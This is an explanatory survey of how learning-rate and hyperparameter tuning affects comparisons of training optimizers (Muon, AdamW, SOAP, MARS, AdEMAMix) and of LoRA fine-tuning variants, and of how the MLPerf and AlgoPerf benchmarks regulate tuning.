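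A small error in one setting can change a ranking. On the 520-million-parameter model at 160 tokens per parameter, doubling SOAP's best learning rate raised its loss from 2.899 to 2.906, the same as MARS's. In a similar case, Wen and colleagues write that Nesterov AdamW beat Muon on the smallest model at 320 tokens per parameter. Nesterov AdamW's loss of 3.200 was lower than the 3.202 Muon reached at a learning rate of 0.008, but Muon reached 3.192 at 0.004.

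Comparing unfinished runs adds another source of error. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays. Many optimizers take an early lead by lowering the loss quickly, then level off. Changing only the weight decay can produce the same misleading early lead. Like Kaddour and colleagues, Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final results.

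### AdEMAMix and MARS ahead of Muon

A second large benchmark from about the same time produced a different ranking. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimizer at about 20 tokens per parameter and mostly kept those settings for other training lengths, with some retuning for longer runs.

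Their best optimizer overall was AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of gradients to AdamW. MARS came second on the largest model. It corrects each gradient by adding a multiple of its change since the previous step, then applies the usual AdamW update.

Both beat Muon by a clear margin at 720 million parameters. SOAP beat AdamW in runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones.

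Semenov and colleagues tested two versions of Muon. The basic one applies weight decay only to the embeddings, the last layer and a few other parameters. D-Muon, which comes from Moonshot AI's paper, applies it to the weight matrices as well and did much better at every size. Wen and colleagues' Muon also applies weight decay to these matrices, so D-Muon is the version to compare with theirs.

Despite their different rankings, both studies found that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should fall to nearly zero. Semenov and colleagues showed that stopping the decay at 10 percent of the peak, as many published recipes do, gives much worse results than stopping at 1 percent. They also examined the setup of the SOAP paper, whose AdamW baseline Wen and colleagues consider one of the better ones. AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million parameters when they used stronger weight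 decay, let the learning rate fall further and left out an extra term in the loss.

Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results don't contradict its first place. The two studies conflict directly over MARS, which beat Muon in one and lost to it in the other.

### Batch size, learning rates and embeddings

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce noise, so Wen and colleagues expect them to have an advantage when batches are small.

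This explanation doesn't fit MARS. In Semenov and colleagues' experiments, MARS did poorly at the smallest batch size, much better at 131,000 tokens, and came second at 262,000. It was second again on the 720-million-parameter model, with batches of 1 million tokens. AdEMAMix led at both small and large batch sizes, so small batches can't be the only reason for its lead either. Larger batches may still help Muon, as other studies have found, but in these experiments they also helped MARS.

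The range of learning rates is a more promising explanation. Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates for their 520-million-parameter model between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 on their largest model. When Semenov and colleagues swept learning rates on a 124-million-parameter model, D-Muon and SOAP did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so higher rates might have been better. MARS performed about equally well across the sweep. A range that stopped too low would therefore have hurt Muon and SOAP but hardly affected MARS.

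For Muon, however, the two studies' rates are on different scales. In a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, a typical entry of $UV^\top$ is $1/32$. Wen and colleagues multiply this by the learning rate alone, so a rate of 0.008 changes a typical parameter by 0.00025 per step. Moonshot AI's version also scales the step to about the size of AdamW's, as *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* describes. For this matrix the scaling factor is about $0.2\sqrt{1024} = 6.4$, so a rate of 0.002 changes a typical parameter by 0.0004. The fourfold difference between 0.002 and 0.008 is therefore not evidence that D-Muon needed a higher rate in its own setup, though it may have.

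Wen and colleagues also report tuning Muon's learning rate for the embeddings separately. Muon uses AdamW for the embeddings and the last layer, and on the largest model their rate was 0.0012, while the rate for the matrices was 0.004 or 0.008. Semenov and colleagues list a separate matrix rate among the settings they tuned for basic Muon, but not for D-Muon. So basic Muon had separately tuned rates, D-Muon had weight decay on its matrices, and neither had both. This could have reduced Muon's performance somewhat, but neither study reports by how much.

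Settling the dispute would take one experiment that compares MARS, AdEMAMix and Muon on the same data and batch size, with learning rates extending well past each optimizer's best and a separate learning rate for the embeddings in the Muon runs.

### Diffusion models

In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (September 2026), Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues tested whether these results extend to diffusion models, which generate text or images by gradually removing noise or filling in blanks. They compared seven optimizers on four tasks, using models with 17 to 137 million parameters. Each optimizer got 100 search trials on two of the tasks and 50 on the other two, with each trial running for a fifth of the full training length. They then retrained each optimizer's best configuration at full length with three seeds.

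Lower is better in every column. The image score, FID, measures how far the statistics of generated faces are from those of real photographs.

| Optimizer | text8, characters (bits per character) | QM9, molecules (perplexity) | LM1B, news text (perplexity) | CelebA-64, faces (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.815 | 2.072 | 68.2 | 6.9 |
| Muon | 1.813 | 2.069 | 61.6 | 8.6 |
| SOAP | 1.807 | 2.066 | 69.5 | 10.5 |
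| MARS | 1.853 | 2.074 | 66.6 | 12.0 |
| MARS-M, which adds MARS's correction to Muon | 1.807 | 2.076 | 62.2 | 6.3 |
| Lion | 1.851 | 2.068 | Diverged | 11.5 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 1.919 | 2.085 | 101.5 | 15.3 |

On text8 and CelebA-64, no optimizer beat tuned AdamW by more than seed variation could explain. SOAP, Lion and Muon beat it on QM9 by less than 0.3 percent. These gaps are smaller than the spread between seeds, but each seed shifted all the optimizers' results together, so comparing them seed by seed still shows a consistent difference.

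AdamW clearly lost to Muon on LM1B. Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 against AdamW's 68.2, a loss gap of 0.10, which is several times Muon's lead on any of Wen and colleagues' models at 160 tokens per parameter. The LM1B runs lasted only 30,000 steps, 3 percent of the usual length for this task, and the leading curves were still falling at the end. Muon learned faster over this short run, but longer training might shrink the gap.

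The image result is also provisional. On CelebA-64, the best values for Muon and MARS-M lay at the edge of the search range, and Bolatov and colleagues had not searched the wider range. The ranking also depended on the measure of quality. The optimizers' losses differed by only 1.8 percent, yet their FID scores differed by more than a factor of two, and SOAP had the lowest loss but ranked fourth on FID.

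On text8, Schedule-Free AdamW had the lowest loss at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500. The other six optimizers all overtook it as their learning rates fell over the last 6,000 steps. Stopping the comparison at step 25,000 would therefore have ranked it first instead of last.

Muon's average was better than MARS's on all four tasks, which modestly supports Wen and colleagues' ranking of the two. But the models were small, and the MARS code lacked the published method's limit on gradient size. The full ranking of the optimizers was not the same on all four tasks, so even a carefully tuned comparison on one task is weak evidence about the others.

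### Evidence above 1.2 billion parameters

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, NVIDIA researchers report results from much larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and one with 72 billion, 8 billion of them active. They scaled Muon's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's and gave both optimizers the same learning rate and weight decay, rather than tuning the learning rate separately for each.

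They trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens with each optimizer, using batches of 25 million tokens. Muon had the lower training loss. The Muon model scored 58.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 54.5 for AdamW, and averaged 82.5 against 79.7 on two mathematics tests. The coding averages were equal. The AdamW run was the original baseline for this model, so its settings were probably reasonable, and a learning rate borrowed from AdamW would be more likely to handicap Muon than to favor it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Muon can still help at this scale, although the batches were over 20 times as large as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, which may favor Muon.

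The 72-billion-parameter comparison is harder to interpret because Muon used twice AdamW's batch size and, unlike AdamW, a schedule that gradually increased the batch size early in training. The Muon model averaged 4.5 points higher on coding and 3.3 points lower on mathematics. NVIDIA's researchers also found that AdamW got worse at still larger batch sizes, where they adjusted the learning rate by a square-root rule. Adam's earlier apparent failure on BERT at large batch sizes went away after tuning, so AdamW needs to be tuned and re-run at these larger batch sizes before anyone can attribute the worse results to the optimizer.

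Moonshot AI also used a Muon variant, MuonClip, to train its production model Kimi K2. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2 as the notable exception to AdamW's dominance among the large 2024 and 2025 models they cite. This shows that Muon can train a model at that scale and that Moonshot considered it worth the trouble. It doesn't confirm the twofold speedup Moonshot had reported, because a much smaller gain would also justify choosing Muon. A token speedup of 1.1 reduces the training data needed by 9 percent, which saves a lot of money on an expensive run if the extra work per step is small. Measuring the speedup at that scale would require an equally large, separately tuned AdamW run.

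Pretraining loss may also be the wrong measure for a model that will be trained further. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that once the pretraining data exceeded a certain amount, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon. Larger models reached that point at fewer tokens per parameter.

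## LoRA variants against plain LoRA with a tuned learning rate

Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or one of its many variants, whose developers have reported large gains over plain LoRA. Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can check these claims by testing each method at a dozen learning rates. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, did this for nine variants and found that their best scores are all close to plain LoRA's.

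### What LoRA trains and what its variants change

A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product corrects the layer's output $h$:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, typically between 4 and 256, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the user can add the correction to $W$ so that the model runs as fast as before.

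A variant may change how $A$ and $B$ start, how they enter the formula or how the optimizer updates them. Lee and colleagues cite these gains for an example of each:

| Variant | What it changes | Gain its developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | Initialization: starts $BA$ as the strongest components of $W$ | About 10% over LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
| DoRA | Architecture: trains the length and direction of each column of weights separately | 37.2% over LoRA on commonsense questions |
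| LoFT | Optimizer: adjusts gradients and Adam's running averages to imitate full fine-tuning | A further 40.0% over DoRA in the same setting |

PiSSA uses the singular value decomposition of $W$, with singular values $\sigma_i$ in descending order, and starts from

$$B_0A_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

PiSSA initializes LoRA's two matrices from the largest singular components of the pretrained weights $W$. It subtracts the product of these matrices from the frozen weights, so the model's initial outputs don't change. MiLoRA does the same with the smallest components. OLoRA uses a different decomposition of $W$, LoRA-GA uses a decomposition of the gradient, and Init[AB] gives both matrices random values.

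### How often papers tuned the baseline

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that compare a new variant with plain LoRA. They counted a paper as tuning the learning rate if it tried at least three values for plain LoRA on a text-generating language model. Only 18 papers did. The other 46, which Lee and colleagues describe as using a fixed learning rate, include the papers on PiSSA, DoRA and LoFT. Only one of the 64 tuned both the learning rate and the batch size and compared several ranks.

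"Fixed" is slightly too harsh for some of the 46 papers. The LoRA-GA paper tried two learning rates, for example, and others tuned only on small models of a different type.

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, applied a stricter test to another set of 64 papers. Seven documented choosing among at least three learning rates for both methods, using separate validation data. Most of the others were unclear about tuning, so some may have tuned without reporting it. Nine papers reported repeated training runs for both methods.

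### Ten methods across a wide range of learning rates

Lee and colleagues tested whether more tuning would change the results. They trained plain LoRA and the variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, using mathematics, commonsense, coding and instruction-following tasks. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over a range wide enough to include the best rate for each method.

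All ten methods ran on the two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B. Only four variants ran on the two Llama 2 models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters, with one run per setting instead of three. The instruction-following test compared only LoRA and DoRA.

The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics tests for Qwen3-0.6B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | DoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead over LoRA |
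|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000063 | 31.94 | 39.29 | 48.11 | 16.17 |
| 0.00002 | 48.37 | 48.09 | 49.43 | 1.06 |
| 0.000063 | 49.27 | 49.25 | 48.44 | −0.83 |
| 0.0002 | 49.60 | 49.33 | 43.84 | −5.76 |
| 0.00063 | 47.08 | 46.92 | 34.37 | −12.71 |
| 0.002 | 1.27 | 10.14 | 17.35 | 16.08 |
| Best for each method | 49.60 | 49.45 | 49.43 | −0.17 |

PiSSA scores 16 points higher than plain LoRA at the lowest of these learning rates and almost 13 points lower at 0.00063. When each method's rate is tuned separately, the difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The best scores of all ten methods lie within 0.84 points of each other. GraLoRA, which divides the correction into a grid of smaller ones, scored highest, and OLoRA scored lowest.

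PiSSA's best learning rate is a tenth of LoRA's, but both curves are fairly flat near the top. At 0.000036, each method is within 0.8 points of its own best score, so using that shared learning rate could have given a reasonable comparison. On Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Llama model at rank 128, the best rates differ only about two- to threefold.

That smaller mismatch can still create a large false gain. On the Llama model, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA scored 29.84 percent in mathematics and LoRA scored 22.69 percent, a lead of about 7 points that is close to the gain PiSSA's developers reported. When each method used its best learning rate, LoRA scored 35.66 percent and PiSSA scored 35.31 percent.

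In mathematics, the best and worst methods differed by 0.52 points on Gemma, 0.43 on the smaller Llama model and 1.81 on the larger one. In coding on the smaller Llama model, plain LoRA came last, 1.75 points behind the top method, Init[AB]. Plain LoRA's best coding score came at a smaller batch size, however, and the deficit shrinks to 0.88 points when each method uses the better of two batch sizes.

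Lee and colleagues took most of their fixed settings from the PiSSA recipe and used the same learning-rate schedule for every method, a cosine decay with warmup over the first 3 percent of the steps. The original DoRA, MiLoRA and Init[AB] experiments used linear decay. Tuning the schedule as well might change differences of a few tenths of a point.

### Curvature and the best learning rate

The curvature of the loss helps explain why some variants need lower rates. Suppose that the loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent changes $x$ to

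$$(1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

At $\eta = 1/\lambda$, a single step reaches the minimum. Above $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots and leaves $x$ further from the minimum than before. A network's loss has many directions that share one learning rate, so the most sharply curved direction sets the limit. Its curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If this eigenvalue is ten times as large, the highest stable learning rate is a tenth as high.

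A single weight, $w = w_0 + ba$, shows how initialization affects curvature. Changing $b$ slightly moves $w$ by $a$ times as much, and changing $a$ moves it by $b$ times as much. If the loss has curvature $c$ in $w$ and its slope is negligible, the largest curvature in terms of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\lambda_{\max} = c\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

Plain LoRA starts with $b = 0$, so the initial curvature is $ca^2$. Giving $b$ the same size as $a$ doubles the curvature. Making both larger raises it further, as PiSSA does by starting from the strongest components of $W$.

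Lee and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue at the start of training, separately for each layer. These are their results for one type of weight matrix in Qwen3-0.6B:

| Variant | Curvature relative to LoRA's | LoRA's best learning rate divided by the variant's |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | About 2 | 1.8 |
| MiLoRA | About 2 | 3.2 |
| PiSSA | About 10 | 10 |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | Up to 100 | About 18 |

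Variants with higher curvature generally need lower learning rates, but a hundredfold rise in curvature goes with only an 18-fold fall in the best rate. The formula describes plain gradient descent, while Lee and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each step. Curvature also changes during training, and they measured it only at the start. The explanation therefore applies to variants that change the initialization, but not to DoRA or LoFT, which may start with the same curvature as LoRA.

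AdamW's update rule is another reason to expect the same pattern. It largely cancels the size of the gradient, so each step moves $a$ and $b$ by about $\eta$ and changes $w$ by up to about $\eta(|a|+|b|)$. With larger starting values, the same learning rate can therefore change $w$ more per step, as a higher learning rate would.

The estimate is still useful for narrowing a learning-rate search. It takes about ten minutes per layer on one GPU, and whether a variant's best rate is above or below LoRA's tends to stay the same across models and tasks.

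### Advantages that fade near LoRA's peak

A month earlier, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which covered 20 variants and over 3,000 runs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics examples at eight learning rates and tested it on GSM8K. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 percent and plain LoRA scored 52.82 percent. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.51 percent. The best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59 percent, one more correct answer than plain LoRA out of 1,319 questions.

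LoRA+ gives $B$ a learning rate 16 times as high as $A$'s. At the same nominal rate, it therefore trains $B$ much faster than plain LoRA does, which helps when the nominal rate is too low.

He and colleagues attribute the early leads to plain LoRA's small gradients. Because $B$ starts at zero, $A$ receives no gradient at the first step. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times as large, so it makes progress at learning rates that leave plain LoRA undertrained. A higher learning rate compensates for plain LoRA's slow start and removes the advantage.

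Other variants need higher learning rates than LoRA. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, HiRA scored 53.19 at a rate of 0.00001, 16.6 points below LoRA. HiRA multiplies the correction by the original weights, which slows its learning. AdaLoRA, DoRA and DeLoRA also did poorly at low rates. A comparison at one low rate would have made LoRA-GA look better than it is and HiRA look worse.

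RandLoRA and RaSA were exceptions, slightly beating LoRA on coding. RaSA, which shares part of its correction across layers, also clearly beat LoRA on GLUE, scoring 81.37 to LoRA's 79.66. LoRA reached its best GLUE score at a learning rate of 0.0001 and RaSA at 0.0005, the next rate tried. LoRA might have scored higher at a rate between the two, so the grid was too coarse to establish the size of RaSA's lead. He and colleagues also used one random seed and one rank for most methods, which makes the small differences between methods uncertain.

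*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that, after tuning, LoFT averaged 88.83 percent on five GLUE tasks and plain LoRA with Adam averaged 88.93 percent. Two other variants that change the optimizer, LoRA-Pro and LoRA-RITE, beat plain LoRA on this benchmark. The best scores of the variants tested therefore often match plain LoRA's, but not always.

### Differences at particular ranks

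A variant may help at some ranks but not at others. On Gemma in mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA trailed LoRA by as much as 1.67 points at ranks up to 32, but led by 0.22 at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. DoRA helped most at low ranks, leading LoRA by 1.1 points at rank 8.

Their results on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model provide a check. The table gives each variant's lead over LoRA in percentage points, using the best learning rate and the better of two batch sizes for each method:

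| Variant | Mathematics, rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Coding, rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoRA | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −2.30 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Init[AB] | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.50 | −0.65 | 0.88 |
| MiLoRA | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −2.15 | −1.55 | −0.13 |
| PiSSA | −1.03 | −0.31 | −0.08 | −2.05 | −2.65 | −0.20 |

In mathematics, PiSSA again improves relative to LoRA as the rank rises, and MiLoRA's lead again shrinks. Seeing these patterns on a second model suggests that they are real, though small. DoRA's advantage at low ranks doesn't carry over to coding, where it trails LoRA by 2.30 points at rank 8.

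That coding deficit is doubtful. LoRA scored 36.10 percent at its best learning rate but 33.25 and 32.65 percent at the neighboring rates, and each score comes from a single run. Picking the highest of many noisy scores can easily produce a gap this large.

The rank also changes the best learning rate. For plain LoRA on Gemma, the best rate was 5.6 times as high at rank 4 as at rank 256. On a collection of car photographs, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* selected a rate of 0.01 for LoRA at rank 2 and 0.0003 at rank 512. A paper that compares ranks at one learning rate can therefore miss the benefit of a higher rank. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened in the papers on DoRA, LoFT and GraLoRA.

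### Working over a wider range of learning rates

A variant that only matches LoRA's best result may still be worth using if it is easier to tune. Someone who can do only one run needs a method that does well at a learning rate chosen in advance, which Xu calls default robustness. However, beating LoRA at one low learning rate is poor evidence of robustness, since it may only mean that the variant's whole range of good learning rates is lower than LoRA's.

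On Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, plain LoRA stayed within one point of its best score over a tenfold range of the learning rates tested. The range was 18-fold for MiLoRA and less than sixfold for PiSSA, so by this measure MiLoRA is easier to tune than plain LoRA and PiSSA is harder.

PiSSA fails more gradually than LoRA at very high learning rates. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model at a rate of 0.0011, PiSSA still scored 27.83 percent in mathematics, while LoRA scored zero. But that score is more than 7 points below PiSSA's best, so at this rate PiSSA avoids complete failure but still does not produce a good model.

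*One Rate Is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that its gains are robust to the choice of learning rate. LoRA's update $BA$ is a sum of $r$ components, and the researchers found that in half of LoRA's modules the fastest component moved at least twice as fast as the slowest. Their method, AnLR-LoRA, raises the learning rate of slow components whose gradients point in a consistent direction, while keeping the average rate unchanged. They report gains over LoRA across a wide range of learning rates, so a single badly chosen rate for LoRA couldn't explain them.

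*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) reports how much tuning reduces such a lead for its method, PivotLoRA, on text classification with very few training examples. At the default learning rate, PivotLoRA's average score on three tasks was 0.139 above LoRA's and 0.335 above LoRA+'s, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the best of three rates for each method, the leads fell to 0.045 and 0.031. PivotLoRA's own score rose by only 0.006, so the default was already nearly as good for it as the best rate tried. The rates were a factor of four apart, and a finer search might reduce the remaining leads further.

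### Forgetting and computing cost

Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it already knew, and methods with equal task scores may differ in how much forgetting they cause. Li and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general text. They compared six methods on two language models and an image generator, using three seeds and choosing each method's learning rate on separate data.

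Plain LoRA caused the least forgetting in four of six mathematics settings and on both models in coding. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained for coding, PiSSA raised the loss on general text by 0.043, four times as much as LoRA did. The model trained with PiSSA also solved 40.5 percent of the problems on one coding test, compared with 37.0 percent for the one trained with LoRA, but did slightly worse on another. The 3.5-point lead on the first test is larger than most of those in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so tuning doesn't make the methods interchangeable on every test.

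DoRA had a higher average task score than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, including all four in coding but only two of six in mathematics. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, DoRA would win at least 10 about 9 percent of the time. The count alone therefore doesn't show that DoRA is better, though it may have a small advantage.

DoRA also takes more time and memory to train. In He and colleagues' code, it took 9 hours and 19 minutes and LoRA took 4 hours and 42 minutes, so a user could try two learning rates with LoRA in about the time of one DoRA run. DoRA used 75 percent more memory. Recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them reduced the difference to 4 percent, but DoRA still took almost twice as long.

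Forgetting also depends on the learning rate. On Qwen2.5 7B at the smallest rank, the search selected a high rate for LoRA, and LoRA then forgot more than any other method. Li and colleagues chose the rates by task performance alone, so a user who wants to preserve the model's general abilities might choose a lower rate and find a different ranking.

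## How MLPerf and AlgoPerf regulate tuning

In the cases so far, someone published a comparison and others later found that one side had better settings. A benchmark can limit this problem in advance with rules on what entrants may tune and how tuning affects their scores. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs two such benchmarks for training. MLPerf Training compares computer systems, and AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, so each must hold fixed much of what the other lets entrants change.

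### MLPerf's closed division

An MLPerf score is the time a system needs to train a given model to a given quality. For each task, MLCommons provides a reference program, which entrants adapt to their hardware. The closed division is meant to compare hardware and software on equal terms, so its entrants must use the same model and optimizer as the reference program. The open division gives entrants more freedom.

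MLPerf allows some tuning because Mattson and colleagues found training systems too diverse for identical settings to be fair. Larger systems need larger batches, and with them different learning rates. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write reference programs, requires each program to come with a list of the hyperparameters that entrants may change. The list gives a rule for each one, such as "any positive integer" or a set of permitted values, and names the permitted optimizers if there is more than one.

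These are the rules for four language-model tasks:

| Task | What entrants may choose | What MLCommons prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Batch size, learning rate, warmup | Convergence in line with the reference |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Batch size, learning rate, warmup | Adam's $\epsilon$ and the scale of the starting weights, among others |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Batch size | Fixed values for most settings, and a formula for the learning rate |
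| DeepSeek-V3 | Batch size, from 15,360 up | A formula for the learning rate |

The rules are tightest for the most expensive runs. For the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, MLCommons forbids hyperparameter searches altogether, because few entrants could afford them. The formula for DeepSeek-V3, which MLCommons (2026) introduced with version 6.0 of the suite, sets the learning rate from the batch size $B$:

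$$\eta = 2.4 \times 10^{-5} \sqrt{\frac{B}{16{,}384}}$$

The large-batch experiments showed that square-root rules like this one are unreliable over wide ranges of batch size. But MLCommons expects batches between about 15,000 and 18,000, and over that range the formula changes the learning rate by less than 10 percent, so an imperfect rule can do little harm.

Entrants may also copy each other's settings, which MLPerf calls hyperparameter borrowing. Competitors review each other's entries after the submission deadline, and a 2024 version of the MLPerf submission rules requires them to declare any borrowing by the Monday of the third week of review, two days before the final code and results are due. Borrowing makes a large tuning budget less of an advantage, since rivals can adopt the resulting settings. Entrants in the 405-billion-parameter task may neither borrow settings nor search for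 them.

### Reference convergence points

Even with three adjustable settings, an entrant could find a combination that needs less training data than the reference program, which would make its system look faster than it is. MLPerf guards against this with reference convergence points, which record how much data the reference program needs at each of several batch sizes.

In its guide, MLCommons asks for reference points to be produced with at least three batch sizes and at least twice as many random seeds as the runs an entrant must submit. Most tasks require ten runs from each entrant, so the reference needs at least 20 seeds per batch size. The reference points are due 12 weeks before the submission deadline, and an automatic check then compares each entry with them. Dell Technologies says the reference points set a lower bound on the number of epochs an entry may take to converge.

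*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a report that the user psyhtest filed with MLCommons, describes an entry that failed the check. At a batch size of 32, the 20 reference runs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed an average of 215,040 text samples. After allowing for random variation, the check set a minimum of 206,333. The entry averaged 180,576, 16 percent below the reference average.

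The report proposes that either the entrant slow its training down with a longer warmup and a different learning rate, or NVIDIA submit new reference points. MLPerf treats settings that train a model with 16 percent less data as an error in either the entry or the reference, though in most other comparisons they would be a publishable result. Poor tuning can still lengthen an entrant's training time, but unusually good tuning can shorten it by only about 4 percent in this case. MLCommons is more lenient with entries that use the same hyperparameters as the reference but converge in fewer epochs. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, it adjusts their times to the expected number of epochs.

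The reference needs a separate point for each batch size because larger batches use data less efficiently. The guide lists about 162,000 samples for the same Llama model at a batch size of 16 and about 346,000 at 128. Making the batch eight times larger therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of less than four, from about 10,100 to 2,700. MLPerf does not adjust the score for the extra samples, which makes sense because anyone who trains on a very large system has to process them.

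Random variation can still hide real differences between systems. In early tests of GPT-OSS 20B, the standard deviation of the amount of data needed was about 15 percent of the mean across runs. MLCommons (2026) reduced this to under 5 percent by using the same validation texts every time, standardizing the starting weights and raising Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$. For an average of ten runs, these changes reduce the standard error from about 5 percent to under 2 percent.

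The closed division fixes the optimizer, so its results give little evidence about whether another optimizer would do better. Entries using LARS held the speed records for ResNet-50, but Nado and colleagues point out that entrants had no strong incentive to try to match those records with a standard optimizer.

### How AlgoPerf limits tuning

AlgoPerf's rules allow a training method to win by learning from less data. The benchmark fixes the hardware and nine tasks, each with its own dataset, network, loss function, target score and time limit. Two tasks are image classification and two are speech recognition. The other five are predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting properties of molecules, translation, and language modeling, which was added after the first competition.

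AlgoPerf entrants supply only the training algorithm, so they can't win by changing the network. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues explain that the 2026 version accepts code for five functions, which update the parameters, set up the optimizer and its schedule, select the training examples, choose the batch size and prepare the network for evaluation. Only the batch size may depend on the task, so entrants can't give each task its own learning rate.

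Under external tuning, one of AlgoPerf's two sets of tuning rules, an entrant submits a range of values for each hyperparameter, and the ranges must be the same for every task. The organizers draw five settings from these ranges, run each one and count only the fastest run to reach the target. Entrants can instead submit a list of five settings. In the first competition, the organizers repeated this procedure with five seeds and took the median time, so each task required 25 runs per entry.

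Under self-tuning, an entrant gets one run per task and must start every run with the same settings. The algorithm may adjust itself or try several settings during the run, but all tuning counts towards that run's training time, according to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page. Because such algorithms may need longer, the first competition gave them three times the external-tuning time limit. The winner never needed more than the external-tuning limit on any task it completed, and the organizers later cut the allowance to 1.5 times that limit.

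AlgoPerf scores entries with performance profiles. For each task, it divides an entry's time to the target by the fastest entry's time. The profile then gives the fraction of tasks on which this ratio, $r$, is no higher than $\tau$. The final score is the area under the profile between $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 4$, divided by 3 so that the maximum is 1. With $n$ tasks, this is the same as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\ \frac{4 - r_i}{3}\right)$$

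where an entry that misses the target gets zero for that task. Suppose that two entries compete on three tasks:

| Task (invented example) | Time, entry A | Time, entry B | Credit, A | Credit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 12 hours | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 10 hours | 12 hours | 1 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Target missed | 15 hours | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Entry A is faster on two of the three tasks but still loses clearly. An entry that is 20 percent slower loses only 0.07 of a task's credit, while one that misses the target loses all of it, however close it comes. The scoring therefore favors algorithms that reach the target on every task over algorithms that are very fast on only some.

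An entry's score also depends on the other entries. If a third entry finished task 1 in two hours, A and B would both get zero credit for that task, even though their own times hadn't changed. In the first competition, one very fast entry on the molecule task reduced several others' credit there to zero.

### The first AlgoPerf competition

The first AlgoPerf competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams, and scoring them took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results on the eight tasks then in use. The baseline under both rulesets was AdamW with Nesterov momentum, tuned separately for each ruleset.

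Distributed Shampoo, a version of the Shampoo optimizer that runs efficiently on several GPUs, won the external-tuning contest. On average, it needed 28 percent less time than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest, needing 8 percent less time than that contest's baseline. It was also 10 percent faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, although that baseline had five attempts at each task.

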